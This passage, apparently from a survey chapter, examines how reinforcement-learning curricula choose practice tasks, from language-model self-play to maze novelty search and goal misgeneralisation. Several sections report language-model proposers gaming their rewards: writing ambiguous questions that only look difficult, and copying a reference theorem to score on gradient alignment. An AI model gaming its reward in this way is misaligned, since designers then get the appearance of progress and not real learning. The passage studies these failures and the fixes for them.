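In self-play, a proposer model writes problems and a solver model attempts them. Both usually start as the same language model, and both learn by reinforcement learning. The solver gets a reward for correct solutions, and the proposer gets one for problems that the solver sometimes solves.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies this to programming. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply one of the three:

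- In deduction, it sees the program and an input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and an output and finds an input that produces it.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and writes the program.

For example, the program might return the median of a list, so a deduction task that gives the list 7, 1, 4 has the answer 4. The system gets the correct output by running the program, so the answer key is reliable. It discards programs that crash, are unsafe to run, or give different outputs on repeated runs.

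If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, unless s is 0 or 1. With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns a reward of 0.875, and a problem solved seven times earns 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for problems the solver can barely solve, whereas learnability peaks at a success rate of one half.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted to do the same for maths problems written in ordinary language, where there is no program to run. Their solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. If p̂ is the fraction of answers that match the key, the proposer's reward is

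1 − 2·|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, five matching answers out of ten bring a reward of 1, and nine bring 0.2.

This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6% to about 49.1%. More than a third of the gain didn't depend on training the proposer, because a solver that practised on questions from an untrained proposer reached 45.0%.

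### Fabricated difficulty

This reward's weakness is that p̂ measures agreement between answers, not correctness. Suppose the proposer writes a question about the chance of drawing two red balls from a bag but doesn't specify whether the first ball is put back. If half of the solver's answers assume it is and half assume it isn't, p̂ is 0.5 and the proposer gets the full reward. The solver would find either version easy, so the question looks difficult only because it is ambiguous. The solver then learns to guess which reading won the vote.

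Huang and colleagues try to filter out such questions by training the solver only on those where three to seven of the ten answers match the key, because very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or badly posed question. Without the filter, the average score fell from 49.1% to 47.4% in maths and from 31.2% to 26.7% in general reasoning. But the filter also removes questions that are too hard or too easy, so this test doesn't show how much harm the bad questions did. The researchers inferred the presence of bad questions from the disagreement and didn't count them. The question about the balls would pass the filter, since five of its ten answers match.

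The answer keys also got worse as the questions got harder. With GPT-4o as the judge, 79% of the keys were correct after the first round of training and 63% after the third. Performance eventually fell for every model size tested, after one round for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and after three for the 4-billion-parameter model. Wrong keys probably don't fully explain the decline, because by a different judge's count, the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its keys were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety in the training data may also contribute.

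Running code is a much better safeguard, because a program that always gives the same output can't be ambiguous, but tasks can still be pointlessly difficult. For example, a deduction task could ask for the output of a program that multiplies a dozen large numbers. The solver would often get it wrong, but practising it would teach the solver little about programming.

### Unsolved questions as goalposts

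In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) keep most of Absolute Zero's training loop but give the proposer a target. They started with 601 programming questions from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from coding contests, and kept those that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, failed in all of 100 attempts, both before training and at every saved checkpoint of three ordinary reinforcement learning runs. They then dropped any question that a published Absolute Zero model could solve, or that became solvable in one more run on the hard questions alone. The remaining 146 questions serve as the proposer's targets, or "goalposts".

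Each round of training has four steps:

1. The proposer sees a goalpost and writes an easier variant, called the lemma.
2. The solver attempts the lemma ten times. The algorithm accepts it if three to seven attempts succeed.
3. The proposer sees the lemma, but not the goalpost, and writes a harder variant, called the lift. The algorithm accepts it if one to five attempts out of ten succeed.
4. The solver trains on the accepted lemmas and lifts.

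One goalpost describes a grid in which some cells contain magnets. A man in iron armour can walk between neighbouring cells but gets stuck next to a magnet, and the task is to find how many cells he can reach from the best starting point. In the lemma, the task is to find the largest connected group of open cells in a maze. The lift adds diagonal connections and more complicated walls. Both require the same search as the goalpost, but neither includes the rule about getting stuck.

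With p as the success rate over the ten attempts, the proposer's rewards are

r_lemma = [4p(1−p)]⁵ for p from 0.3 to 0.7

r_lift = 10p · ((1−p)/0.9)⁹ for p from 0.1 to 0.5

and −0.5 outside those ranges.

| Successes out of 10 | Reward for a lemma | Reward for a lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.42 | −0.5 |

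Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate near the target of 0.1. A lift with a true success rate of 0.1 fails all ten attempts 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the proposer then gets −0.5. The proposer's average reward is 0.37 for such a lift and 0.49 for one with a true success rate of 0.2, so the reward favours somewhat easier lifts than the formula suggests.

The algorithm also rejects any proposal that is nearly identical to an earlier one.

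### What the goalposts added

The researchers tested the trained models on 216 later LiveCodeBench questions. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@20 is the chance that at least one of twenty attempts is correct.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| Unguided self-play (Absolute Zero) | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| Guided self-play (GASP) | 18.3% | 33.7% |
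| The 601 real questions | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| Guided self-play and real questions | 19.9% | 34.5% |

Guided self-play beat the unguided version by 2.5 percentage points on pass@20, which is five or six of the 216 questions. It scored slightly higher than ordinary training on the real questions on pass@20 and slightly lower on pass@1.

The comparison with unguided self-play has some weaknesses. The unguided result comes from one published model, while the guided one is an average over three runs. For each of their own runs, Jana and colleagues also picked the checkpoint that scored best on the same 216 questions. The unguided proposer never saw a real contest question, so part of the gain may come from seeing realistic questions of any kind rather than from aiming at unsolved ones. The ablations don't include a run with randomly chosen contest questions as goalposts, which would separate these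 explanations. The unguided model did better on HumanEval+, a set of simpler function-writing problems, scoring 83.5% against 79.7%.

The researchers also counted how many of the 146 goalposts each version solved at least once in 100 attempts, at any checkpoint.

| Version | Solved in each of three runs | Different goalposts solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6, 3, 3 | 11 |
| Difficulty varied only through the algorithm, not the inputs and outputs | 2, 2, 2 | 4 |
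| One step, hard variants only | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| One step, medium variants only | 6, 4, 4 | 11 |
| Near-copies allowed | 5, 8, 5 | 14 |
| Full method and real questions | 9, 2, 3 | 10 |

The model solved just 2 goalposts when it practised only hard variants, so easier stepping stones seem to matter. But it solved as many with a single step of medium difficulty as with the full method, so these counts don't show that the second step is needed. The second step did help on the benchmark, where the full method beat the medium version's pass@20 score of 32.4%. The version that allowed near-copies solved the most goalposts, but it trained for almost four times as many training steps. At an equal number of training steps, it had solved 3.

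Unguided self-play and training on real questions both solved none of the target questions, but this result was guaranteed because the researchers chose questions that those methods had failed to solve. A fresh run of either method might have solved a few by luck. The solutions were also unreliable, and the model often failed a question that it had solved at the previous checkpoint.

### Rewarding measured improvement

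GASP's proposer sees the goalposts, but its reward still depends only on difficulty. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, do the reverse with a method called SOAR. Their proposer, which they call the teacher, never sees the target problems, but its reward is how much the solver, or student, improves on them. In Craftax, a language model had to guess how practice on one task would affect another. SOAR measures the effect by trying it:

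1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 maths problems, with answers.
2. For each set, a copy of the student trains on the problems for ten updates.
3. The algorithm tests the copy on 64 hard problems. The reward for the whole set is the copy's accuracy minus the original student's, averaged over several copies.
4. The copies are thrown away, and the teacher learns from the rewards.

When the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, the algorithm replaces the student with the best copy, so later sets have to help a better student. The signal is weak, since an average gain of less than one problem can trigger a replacement (one extra correct answer out of 64 raises accuracy by 0.016).

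The targets came from two collections of competition problems, MATH and HARP. The researchers kept only the problems that their model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, failed to solve in 128 attempts, and set aside half of them for testing. On the MATH test problems, a student that trained only on hard problems reached a pass@32 of 9.6%. Adding the teacher's problems that had led to replacements raised this by 9.3 points, and raised the HARP score by 4.2 points. Using four times as many attempts per hard problem, without the teacher's problems, added only 2.8 points on MATH.

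For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained teachers in the same way but rewarded them for problems of moderate difficulty. Students learned less from these teachers on average, and the results varied more. Students of one of the three difficulty-trained teachers made little or no progress on any test set. A measure of variety, roughly the number of distinct ideas in 128 problems, was 34.9 for an untrained teacher, 32.0 and 34.7 for teachers rewarded for improvement, and 10.8 for those rewarded for difficulty.

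Answer quality doesn't explain the difference. According to a language model judge, only 33% of the problems that led to replacements had a fully correct answer, and about 63% were well posed. Of the problems from the difficulty-trained teachers, 55% had a fully correct answer. Ill-posed problems may therefore still be useful, at least for a student that is making no progress.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the ability to write useful problems is separate from the ability to solve hard ones, because the trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems. *SWE-growth* (2026) has a similar result for software repair. A student solved 195 of 688 tasks before training and 208 after training with the help of a weaker teacher, which solved 192.

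The hard problems may not need specially designed stepping stones. When Sundaram and colleagues trained a student on the hard problems plus 128 random ordinary MATH problems, it did about as well as when they included all 6,750. Training on the teacher's problems for MATH produced three quarters of the gain from the full set. A designer who already has easier problems on the right subject should therefore try those first.

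Rewarding improvement also requires choosing how to measure it. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), on training models as tutors, concludes that a reward for learning gains is the right objective but isn't sufficient. Depending on how the designer measures learning, the reward can favour telling the student the answer over teaching. SOAR's teacher never sees the problems used to measure improvement, so it can't give away their answers.

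### The cost of measuring improvement

Sundaram and colleagues name the amount of computation as SOAR's main limitation, because every reward requires several training runs. The best available figures come from *CompassPlay* (2026), which reimplemented SOAR for a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Each round took 16 short training runs and 17 tests but produced only two to four different reward values for 256 problems, since every problem in a set gets the same reward.

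Twenty rounds took 109 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour). At that rate, the 200 rounds that Sundaram and colleagues allowed would take about 1,100. During the run, the coding model's scores fell from 46.6% to 42.2% on coding and from 40.5% to 33.2% on maths. These drops are weak evidence against SOAR's accuracy, because they come from a single short run that differed from the original recipe in five ways. The estimate of computing time is more reliable, since the repeated training is part of the method.

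### Rewarding the direction of an update

CompassPlay tries to predict the improvement without running the training. Like ProCuRL-Target in the last section, it starts from the inner product of two gradients, which is large when practice on one task also helps with the other. Here g is the gradient for a proposed task with a verified solution, and g_ref is the gradient for a set of reference problems with known solutions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

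reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ · ‖g_ref‖)

Dividing the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine, which removes the effect of length. Suppose g_ref is (1, 0) and two tasks have gradients (3, 4) and (1, 0). The inner products with g_ref are 3 and 1, but the cosines are 0.6 and 1, so the cosine reward favours the second task, whose gradient points in the same direction as g_ref. In a single pair of runs, the cosine led to better final results than the inner product.

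ProCuRL-Target's score is zero if the agent never succeeds at the target. CompassPlay avoids this problem because g_ref comes from written solutions that the designer has to supply, so it doesn't depend on the solver finding them.

The researchers tested the reward in Absolute Zero's programming loop. The reference consisted of 32 maths problems with solutions. The proposer never saw them, and the solver practised only programming. The table gives average accuracy over the last quarter of training.

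| Proposer's reward | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| No training of the proposer (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty (three runs) | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Alignment with the reference (three runs) | 58.4% | 50.4% |

In maths, the domain the reference represents, rewarding difficulty did no better than leaving the proposer untrained. Rewarding alignment scored 2.7 points higher than rewarding difficulty, though its results varied by about that much between runs.

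Computing the gradients makes each step about a third slower, so it is fairer to compare the methods at equal GPU time. After 40 GPU-hours, alignment was behind difficulty on both coding and maths, but after 69 it led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on maths. It reached its full lead only at the end of its run, which took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for difficulty. The experiment doesn't show whether difficulty would have caught up with the extra time.

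### A proposer that copied its reference

The second test used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The solver had to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible, and the proposer wrote further theorems for practice. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and g_ref came from the solver's proof because there were no outside solutions to use as a reference.

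Copying the theorem shown is the easiest way to write one whose proof has the same gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies of the theorem shown. In an earlier sample, 78% were exact copies apart from the names. With the difficulty reward, the share of close copies was below 1%.

The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the overlap in wording between the two theorems, from 0 to 1, so an exact copy gets no reward. The share of close copies stayed below 0.5% in the later part of training. With this correction, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward. That took 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652, or 40% fewer.

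The saving looks large because progress was slow by then. After 150 iterations with each reward, the totals were 2,031 and 2,010 theorems, from only one run per method. Novelty alone doesn't explain the gain, since a proposer rewarded only for novelty did worse than one rewarded for difficulty.

A proposer that is shown the reference and rewarded for similarity to it may copy it. GASP shows its proposer the goalposts, but all ten attempts at a copy of an unsolved goalpost fail, which gives the proposer a reward of −0.5. Sundaram and colleagues left example problems out of their teacher's instructions partly because the teacher often copied them in early trials.

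### What carries over from small environments

Difficulty-driven practice has the same central weakness when training language models. Two programming tasks with the same success rate can differ greatly in value to the designer, just as two positions in a maze can. Self-play also needs repetition penalties or novelty filters to keep tasks varied, just as Racanière and colleagues' setter needed a coverage loss to stop it from proposing the same few goals.

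The benefit of a target was much smaller for language models than in Craftax. In Craftax, information about relevance raised the success rate for placing a furnace from 0% to 79%, while in the language model experiments, using a target usually improved results by a few percentage points over using difficulty. This is likely because the furnace-building agent started with no skills, while a pretrained model already has most of the skills it needs, so even problems from an untrained proposer help it.

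Language also makes it harder to tell whether a practice task is valid. A maze may contain unreachable positions, but the simulator can always check whether the agent has reached its goal. A maths question can be ambiguous or be paired with a wrong answer, and there is no simulator to detect the error. This is less of a problem in programming and formal proof, where a computer can check the solution.

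Written problems have no coordinates, so the interpolation methods can't move practice towards the target in small steps. GASP instead asks a language model to find the intermediate problems. Jana and colleagues found that the model often borrowed the original question's story rather than its underlying idea, and often made problems harder just by adding constraints. One goalpost is about a man who eats dishes in order until their total sweetness or saltiness passes a limit, and its lemma keeps the man, the sweetness and the saltiness. A problem about packing a lorry might be better practice, but a model that relies on surface resemblance wouldn't find it.

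## When the target is unknown, broad or misleading

GASP's language model searched for practice problems that resembled the target, but the path to a target can pass through states that look further from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You escape by pushing them together, which seems to trap them more firmly, so a learner rewarded for moving its fingers apart will stay stuck.

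Lehman and Stanley conclude that some problems are best solved by ignoring the goal. Other, less bold arguments for undirected exploration apply when the designer wants the agent to learn many tasks at once, does not yet know what the agent will have to do, or has a target that leaves out the situations that matter.

### Targets that point the wrong way

Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive if it points search in the wrong direction. They studied this with evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Each network in a population of small neural networks controlled a robot in a maze for a fixed time. An algorithm scored the results, and the networks with the highest scores reproduced with random changes. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed roughly where the goal was, but it couldn't see the whole maze.

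The obvious way to score a robot in a maze is by how close it is to the goal when time runs out. Lehman and Stanley designed two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. In the medium maze, the robot can beat the dead end's score by going part of the way along a more difficult path. In the hard maze, the search has to go through places with much worse scores before it finds the goal.

Suppose a dead end stops 2 metres from the goal, while the open route first turns a corner 8 metres from it. Robots in the dead end score better than robots at the corner, so the networks that had found the right route leave no descendants.

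Novelty search replaces the distance to the goal with

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where x describes what the robot did, for example the place where it ended up, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours. The algorithm looks for these in the current population and in an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. With k = 3, a robot that stops in the dead end 0.1 metres from three earlier ones scores 0.1. A robot at the corner whose nearest neighbours are 2, 3 and 4 metres away scores 3, so its network reproduces. The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop.

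In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer attempts than search by distance. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reran the comparison, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 93 of 100 runs and a harder one in 85, while search by distance never solved the harder one. In another rerun, *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), search by distance solved the medium maze in all 50 runs, though about half as fast as novelty search, and failed in all 50 on both the hard and the "super-hard" maze. Novelty search solved the super-hard maze in only 14 of 50 runs.

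### What these mazes rule out

Search by distance is greedy because it selects whichever robot ended up nearest to the goal, even if that position is a dead end. CURROT failed behind a wall for the same reason until its distance measure accounted for the path around the wall. A designer can sometimes fix this problem by changing how distance is measured, without giving up the target.

Many targeted methods use other criteria besides closeness to the target. DISCOVER, for instance, also weighs achievability and novelty. A dead end that the agent has visited many times gets no novelty bonus, so the agent has a reason to look elsewhere. The maze experiments didn't include such a method, so they don't show that novelty alone would beat one.

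The mazes also allow only a small range of behaviours, because a robot's final position has just two coordinates and walls limit where it can be. Lehman and Stanley address the worry that a search for novelty could meander endlessly by arguing that many different networks produce the same behaviour and that the task restricts which behaviours are possible. They recommend the method for tasks with a deceptive objective, an intuitive way to describe behaviour and a limited range of possible behaviours. The six-dimensional drone task, with its 330 million cells, doesn't meet the last condition.

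Choosing how to describe behaviour also takes some knowledge of the target. A robot described by its final position earns rewards for reaching new places. If the designer had described it by how often it turned, it could have scored well by spinning on the spot in new ways.

One part of Lehman and Stanley's argument still holds. The more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to say in advance which steps lead to it. A language model can rate a wooden pickaxe as useful for making a furnace because people have written down the rules of such games. If nobody has solved a problem, there may be no such knowledge, and an agent that has never come near the target can't learn to estimate reliably how far away it is. An estimate of relevance may then be as misleading as distance measured straight through a wall, in which case a designer has little to lose by ignoring it.

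### A hundred targets at once

A designer may instead want the agent to learn everything on a long list. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) tried this at OpenAI with 107 Minecraft items, from dirt to diamond tools. The agent received the code of one item and earned a reward of 1 if it obtained that item within five minutes. Many items require obtaining others first. The researchers counted an item as learned once the agent's success rate reached 5%.

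| How the agent practised | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Random items | 17 |
| Random items, with a fixed bonus | 43 |
| Random items, with an adjusted bonus | about 70 |
| Items with the most learning progress, with an adjusted bonus | 82 |

Kanitscheider and colleagues gave the agent a small bonus for each kind of item it collected in an episode, whatever its current goal. They did this because an agent given an unfamiliar goal doesn't know which of its skills apply and may act at random. With the bonus, it still gathers and crafts items, and sometimes obtains the goal item by chance.

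A fixed bonus can distract the agent from a hard goal, because the agent can earn it by picking up easy items instead. The adjusted bonus therefore covered only items with a success rate below 10%. This reduced the distraction enough that the researchers could make the bonus ten times as large.

Most of the improvement came from the bonus. It raised the total from 17 to about 70 while the agent was still practising random items, and learning progress then added about 12 more. Kanitscheider and colleagues never tested the curriculum without the bonus, so the results don't show whether learning progress would have worked by itself. Each figure comes from a single run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. The researchers say results varied little between runs, but they published the study as "partial work" and acknowledged that comparisons were missing.

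They measured learning progress as the difference between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the success rate, after transforming both with

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

Early gains therefore raise f more than later ones. Raising an item's success rate from 10% to 20% adds 0.19 to f, while raising it from 60% to 70% adds only 0.02. The formula suits a designer who wants as many items as possible at a modest success rate. It would be a poor choice for one who needs reliable skills, because a rise from 95% to 99.99% adds less than 0.01.

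The curriculum used the absolute difference to guard against forgetting. A version that counted only gains reached 79 items but repeatedly lost many of them. When the agent improved at a surface item such as a sapling, this version sent it to the surface more often, where it improved at other surface items and forgot how to mine. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the total dropped sharply. It recovered after another one or two thousand updates, once the curriculum detected progress underground again.

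### Targets that come later

A designer may not have a list of tasks, for example when training an agent that other people will use for their own purposes. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) presents ULEE, a method for this case that trains an agent on goals the system sets for itself, without any reward from the designer.

The agents in earlier sections received their goal as an input. ULEE's agent doesn't, because its future tasks may be impossible to describe in a form it would recognise. It makes a series of attempts at the same task and remembers what it saw, what it did and when it got a reward. Training rewards it for the whole series, so it learns to use the early attempts to find out what the task is. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

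The difficulty of a goal g is

d(g) = 1 − (success rate over the last five attempts)

and the earlier attempts don't count. Suppose the agent never achieves a goal on its first attempt but achieves it 40% of the time after fifteen. Goal GAN would reject that goal as too hard. Under ULEE its difficulty is 0.6, and it qualifies for practice. Another goal might have a success rate of 50% at first and 100% later. It looks ideal by the usual measure, but ULEE gives it a difficulty of 0 because the agent already works it out without further training.

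For each new environment, ULEE goes through four steps:

1. A second agent explores the environment for two episodes and records some of the states it reaches as candidate goals.
2. A prediction network estimates how difficult each candidate is, and the algorithm picks a random one with a difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9.
3. The main agent practises that goal over 20 or more episodes. Its success rate at the end becomes training data for the prediction network.
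4. The second agent trains to reach states that the network rates as difficult.

Pappalardo tested ULEE in small grid worlds where objects can change into others when the agent picks them up or puts them side by side. In the simplest of the three benchmarks, the agent could achieve every goal directly in a four-room house. The other two had four and six rooms, and the agent sometimes had to trigger a rule or two before the goal became possible. Each benchmark drew on a million combinations of goal, rules and objects. ULEE practised in 90% of them without seeing their goals, and was tested on the other 10%.

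Given 20 episodes per task, the agent reached more than twice as many of the test goals as either random behaviour or DIAYN, an older method that learns a set of skills a classifier can tell apart. Its average return also rose over repeated attempts, up to threefold by the thirtieth. However, on two of the three benchmarks, it got no reward on 60% of the tasks.

In the ablations, measuring difficulty after adaptation worked better than using the success rate on first attempts, and the gap was larger on harder benchmarks. Versions in which the second agent moved at random improved early and then stagnated.

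Pappalardo also continued training on 2,048 of the test tasks with their real rewards. For up to a billion steps, agents that started from ULEE did better than agents that started from DIAYN or from scratch, including one with a curiosity bonus. But this comparison leaves out the more than 6 billion steps that ULEE had already used in pre-training. A designer with only one set of tasks could have used those steps to train on them directly. This kind of pre-training is worthwhile when many later users can reuse the pre-trained agent.

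A further test used standard grid puzzles with different layouts. These are the average returns on five of them after 20 episodes of adaptation. ULEE and DIAYN need a definition of what counts as a goal, so each appears twice, with a different definition each time. One definition counts the objects of each kind in the grid, and the other uses the exact arrangement of the grid and the agent's position.

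| Puzzle | Random actions | DIAYN, counts | DIAYN, arrangement | ULEE, counts | ULEE, arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Find a key and go through a door (8×8) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Cross an empty room (16×16) | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Find the goal in four rooms | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

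The definition of a goal mattered as much as the method. ULEE did well on locked doors when goals were defined by object counts and failed when they were defined by arrangements, while the reverse was true for crossing an empty room. Object counts probably direct practice towards changing things, and arrangements towards going to places. The empty-room figures are imprecise because each method had only four runs and results varied widely between them, but the contrast on the first two puzzles is too large to be chance. A designer who doesn't know the future tasks still has to guess what they will involve.

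### Leaving out the boring tasks

A designer may have no specific list of tasks but still want the agent to learn things worth learning. Learning progress doesn't measure whether something is worth learning. An agent could go on forever learning to arrange cutlery in slightly new ways and make measurable progress each time.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) still weights tasks by learning progress but adds a filter. A language model predicts which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting, based on a description of the environment, a list of what the agent can already do and some examples of interesting choices. The algorithm then multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001.

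The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The researchers treated 15 tasks from the game as interesting and added 90 boring repeats, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that always failed. If learning progress were the same on all 105 possible tasks, the boring ones would get 86% of the practice without the filter and 0.6% with it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks given as written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks. In the kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The table gives medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned once the agent's success rate reaches 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

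| Tasks learned | Random practice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all 105 possible tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring Crafter tasks, though it hardly practised them. An agent that can reliably collect wood for a pickaxe can presumably also collect seven pieces of wood.

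The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The two other methods used randomly generated tasks, which could require up to ten conditions in sequence, while OMNI instructed GPT-4 to suggest tasks the agent could learn. Since the evaluation covered only tasks that had come up in training, OMNI may have led partly because its tasks were easier.

In terms of the designer's objective J, OMNI gives every interesting task a weight of 1 and every boring one a weight of 0.001. Weighted learning progress works here because the interesting tasks include easy ones, like collecting wood, that the agent can make progress on from the start. It failed in Craftax when all the weight was on placing a furnace, which the agent couldn't yet do. A vague target can therefore be easier to train on than a precise one.

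OMNI assumes that what people find interesting is what the designer needs, and the experiments test this only weakly. In Crafter, the researchers defined boring tasks as repeats, and GPT-3 recognised them almost as well as a perfect filter would have. It also handled boring tasks that were combinations of interesting ones or the same task reworded. But repeats can be useful. In Craftax, the best run learned to collect 64 pieces of wood by practising with smaller amounts. OMNI's filter might have discarded those practice tasks, because it compares tasks with what the agent can already do, not with the designer's goal.

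Zhang and colleagues expect the filter to fail if a task generator is trained to produce whatever the language model rates as interesting. The generator would probably find tasks that the model rates highly but people find boring. Zhang and colleagues suggest correcting the model with human feedback during training.

### Targets that leave out the telling cases

A designer can have a clear target and a correct reward and still get the wrong behaviour. Suppose a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that has learned to find cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere after training, the first mouse still navigates well, but it goes to the empty corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but behaves as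 if it had a different goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when this can happen. Let α be the fraction of training levels that separate the intended goal from the look-alike, and let returns range from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the look-alike loses at most 1 on each of those levels and is optimal on the rest, so its average loss in training is at most α. In practice, training stops within some distance ε of the optimal return. If α is no larger than ε, it can stop at a policy that pursues the look-alike. For example, with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.01, training can end with a mouse that ignores the cheese completely.

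The loss after training can be large. If a fraction β of the new levels separate the two goals, and pursuing the look-alike goal loses more than C on each of those levels, the average loss is more than βC. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the average loss is more than 0.72.

The proposed remedy is to choose levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so a regret-based curriculum would keep showing it those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the remedy works if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret. That minimum is zero when the agent sees the whole level, because it could in principle act perfectly in every level. The trained agent's regret is then at most ε on any mixture of levels, including those it meets later. The guarantee is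 weaker if the agent sees only part of the level.

The theorem assumes that the curriculum can find the worst levels, but a practical method has to sample them first. If one level in 100 has its cheese away from the corner, a random sample of 1,000 contains ten of them. A memory that keeps the 100 levels with the highest regret will hold all ten, which raises their share of practice from 1% to 10%, and further sampling raises it again. If the sample contains none, the memory cannot increase practice on them.

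The researchers tested this in three mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so an agent could learn to go to the dish instead of the cheese. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test, so an agent could learn to collect keys for their own sake. Levels that distinguished the intended goal from the look-alike made up 0.001% to 10% of the training levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

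Training on random levels produced the look-alike behaviour in the first and third mazes until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended behaviour. In the second maze, 1% was enough to prevent it. In the first maze, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at 1%, and some did so at lower rates. The most reliable method combined ACCEL, which also edits levels to make new ones, with exact regret values that a graph algorithm computed from the maze. It performed well in all three mazes at every nonzero rate tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

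Exact regret is rarely available, though. In the third maze, ACCEL did worse than random levels when it had to estimate the best achievable return from the agent's past returns. The informative levels had only a few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return there by chance. This made the estimated regret too low, and the curriculum favoured the wrong levels. JaxNav had already shown that such estimates can be unreliable.

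The regret-based methods also failed when none of the training levels distinguished the two goals, unless ACCEL's edits could create a level that did. The designer must therefore be able to generate situations outside the original target. The reward must also be correct in those situations, and a hand-written reward is most likely to be wrong in unusual ones.

These results come from small grid worlds, but they show that practising exactly the tasks the designer listed, in the listed proportions, can be worse than choosing tasks by difficulty. The regret-based curriculum was undirected only in its choice of levels. It still needed the designer's reward for finding cheese in order to measure regret.

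### Which family suits which target

Targeted practice is the better choice for a few specific goals that make up a small part of what the agent could learn, provided the agent has information about how to move towards them, such as a map, a critic that generalises well or written knowledge of the task. Without such information, a target is useful for recognising success but can't guide practice, and novelty or learning progress is a reasonable default if the space of behaviours is small. In a large space, neither approach works well, and the designer's time is probably best spent learning more about the intermediate steps towards the goal.

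The choice also depends on the number of targets. The targeted drone needed about five practice goals for one destination, while the undirected one needed at least 1,000 to cover every destination within range. Undirected practice therefore requires less practice overall beyond around 200 destinations, or a higher number if the targeted drone can reuse on one trip what it learned on another. In six dimensions, the same calculation gives 200,000. A designer who expects many users with unrelated wishes may well have more than 200 targets, but hardly anyone will have more than 200,000.

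When the list of tasks is long and each one counts equally, choosing tasks by learning progress is simple. As in Craftax, it also loses little performance unless the agent can call its skills as subroutines. If the list is full of near-duplicates, the method needs a filter. A language model can do the filtering, but the designer should check that it doesn't remove tasks that lead to something they want the agent to learn.

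An incomplete target requires both goal-directed and difficulty-driven exploration. The designer's goal should determine the reward, while regret or another measure of difficulty should determine the situations in which the agent pursues that goal. If the agent can't observe everything that matters in those situations, selecting them by difficulty can distort the odds of what it can't see, so the selection also needs SAMPLR's correction.

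## Testing whether the chosen method worked

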